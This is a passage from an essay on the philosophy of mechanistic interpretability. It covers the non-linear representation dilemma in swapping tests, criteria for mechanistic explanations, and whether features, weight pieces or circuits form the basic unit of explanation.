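*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a more general result about the swapping test. In the test, a researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as "the subject is plural". A function φ translates the network's activations into new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. The researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from another prompt, translates the result back into activations, and lets the network finish running. If the outputs always match what the algorithm would give after the same swap, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network.

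The theorem says that for any algorithm and any network, there is a φ that passes the test perfectly, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
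- The network performs the task correctly.

A sufficiently complicated φ can work like a lookup table. The second assumption implies that the activations identify the input, so φ can compute the variable's value and store it in any coordinates. The third implies that there are always activations that make the network produce the required output, and φ can map back to those. The algorithm then fits because φ performs the algorithm's computation.

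This also happened in practice, even where the last assumption was false. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink. The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a flexible φ, the algorithm fitted Pythia models with random weights perfectly on test sentences, although those models couldn't do the task. When φ could only rotate or reflect the activations, and so was linear, the fit was close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved as the model got better at the task.

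Limiting φ to linear functions therefore makes the test informative again, but only by assuming that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Without this assumption, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated φ may be, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma.

The claim that a network has a plural *direction* is more informative than the claim that its activations contain the plural in some form. Reading a direction is so simple that the researcher's method can do little of the computation that is credited to the network. The uniqueness theorem for atomic features also has to assume a particular form, in which each text uses only a few directions. Behaviour and activations can select one decomposition once we have specified the form it should take, but they don't determine that form.

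### What makes a unit basic

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. The explanation must be about the network itself, not the surrounding software, so the random draw that picks a word doesn't count. It must also refer to real things, give a continuous chain of causes, and be open to refutation. Explanations based on features, pieces of the weights or circuits could all meet all four, so the conditions don't determine which of these is the basic unit.

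They also describe an explanation that every output has, the full record of the arithmetic that produced it. This record proves, in the smallest possible steps, that the network gives that output, but it is far too long to help anyone understand the output. If "basic" meant only "smallest", the basic units would be single multiplications and additions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is something better to find, an ideal explanation of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it learned. They argue that this explanation is unique by adapting an argument from the philosophy of science: the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they weren't roughly true. Likewise, it would be a miracle if an explanation kept predicting a network's activations at every layer and was confirmed by interventions, yet didn't roughly match what the network does.

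The argument is weaker when the explanation has a flexible part. A perfect fit to a random network was unsurprising, because φ could adapt to anything. Even where success is good evidence that an explanation is true, it isn't evidence that the explanation is the only one. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions but describe the world in different terms.

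Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a given person depends on more than the network. They call explanations theory-laden because researchers bring assumptions to them. Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder, for instance, assumes that features are sparse and linear. Explanations are also value-laden, because someone who wants a safety guarantee needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. There could still be a single ideal explanation if the useful ones are summaries of it made for different purposes.

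Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the ideal they call the "One True Decomposition". In biology, mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a simple activity in an account of a brain circuit but a complicated process in an account of ion channels. Neither level is more real, and which matters more depends on the researcher's goals. On this view, feature splitting seems like a problem only to someone who expects one correct set of features.

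This works well for "plural" and its possible parts for people and objects, since the narrower latents could be part of the broader feature, but it doesn't work for the two versions of "exclusive or". Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same goal and level of detail, and neither version is part of the other. Williams and colleagues say we should judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and control. We can compare such rivals this way, but they can also do equally well.

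*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* treats the choice of unit as a hypothesis and proposes testing it at the neighbouring levels. A researcher who finds one neuron or latent that seems to do a job would then check whether the wider population can do the job without it, while one who finds a pattern across a population would check whether a few neurons are enough. Neuroscientists have run the first kind of test on the prefrontal cortex, where they could still read information about a task from the remaining neurons after excluding those that individually responded to it. For Pythia-70m, we could remove the plural latent for people and see whether the other plural latents still lead the model to write "are" after "teachers".

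The proposal also asks researchers to revisit the choice of unit after working out how the parts fit together, and the case for circuits as the basic unit is strongest at this step. It cites research in which the algorithm a circuit carries out stayed much the same during training and across model sizes, while the components carrying it out changed. A circuit has parts, so it can't be basic in the way an atom is, but it may be the most stable unit to use in an explanation.

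How stable a circuit looks depends on how we describe it. In Yao and colleagues' models, a head in an earlier layer took over much of the signal for subject-verb agreement during training. It remained true that information about grammatical number moves from the subject to the verb, but a description naming the two heads that carried this information no longer held.

### One privileged unit or several

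The case for one basic unit is that a trained network is a definite object. If two decompositions disagree about what removing a part will do, at least one of them is wrong, whatever anyone's goals are. The six-piece and 150-piece accounts of "her" seemed equally good until Braun and colleagues switched the other pieces back on. Harder tests may eliminate more rivals this way. The number of pieces in Braun and colleagues' decomposition also stays steady. This is what we would expect if the weights had a natural division, and it is hard to explain if the method simply cuts as finely as it can.

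Another advantage of looking for that division in weights rather than activations is that training changes the weights, and the same weights apply to every prompt. A unit found in the weights could explain behaviour on untested texts, whereas a latent may reflect the texts used to train the autoencoder. But VPD also uses texts to decide which pieces matter, so it only reduces this dependence.

The case for several units rests on the variety of questions people ask, and it is compatible with the network being a definite object. Explaining why the model wrote "her" rather than "his" requires the pieces that represent femaleness. Explaining why it wrote "her" rather than "a" requires the response to "lost", and explaining why the same model attends to recent words requires a pair of pieces that spans several heads. Even with a perfect list of the smallest pieces, we would still have to decide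 which to group together, and the grouping that answers one question can hide the answer to another.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to. The first is about whether a proposed part behaves as its description predicts, which experiments can settle. The second is about which accurate description to use, which depends on the foil. A researcher can consistently hold that "plural" and "plural people" are both good units for different questions, and that the six-piece account of "her" is wrong about the full model. Pluralism is not a reason to accept the six pieces, and "plural" should not be rejected only because someone has found a way to divide it.
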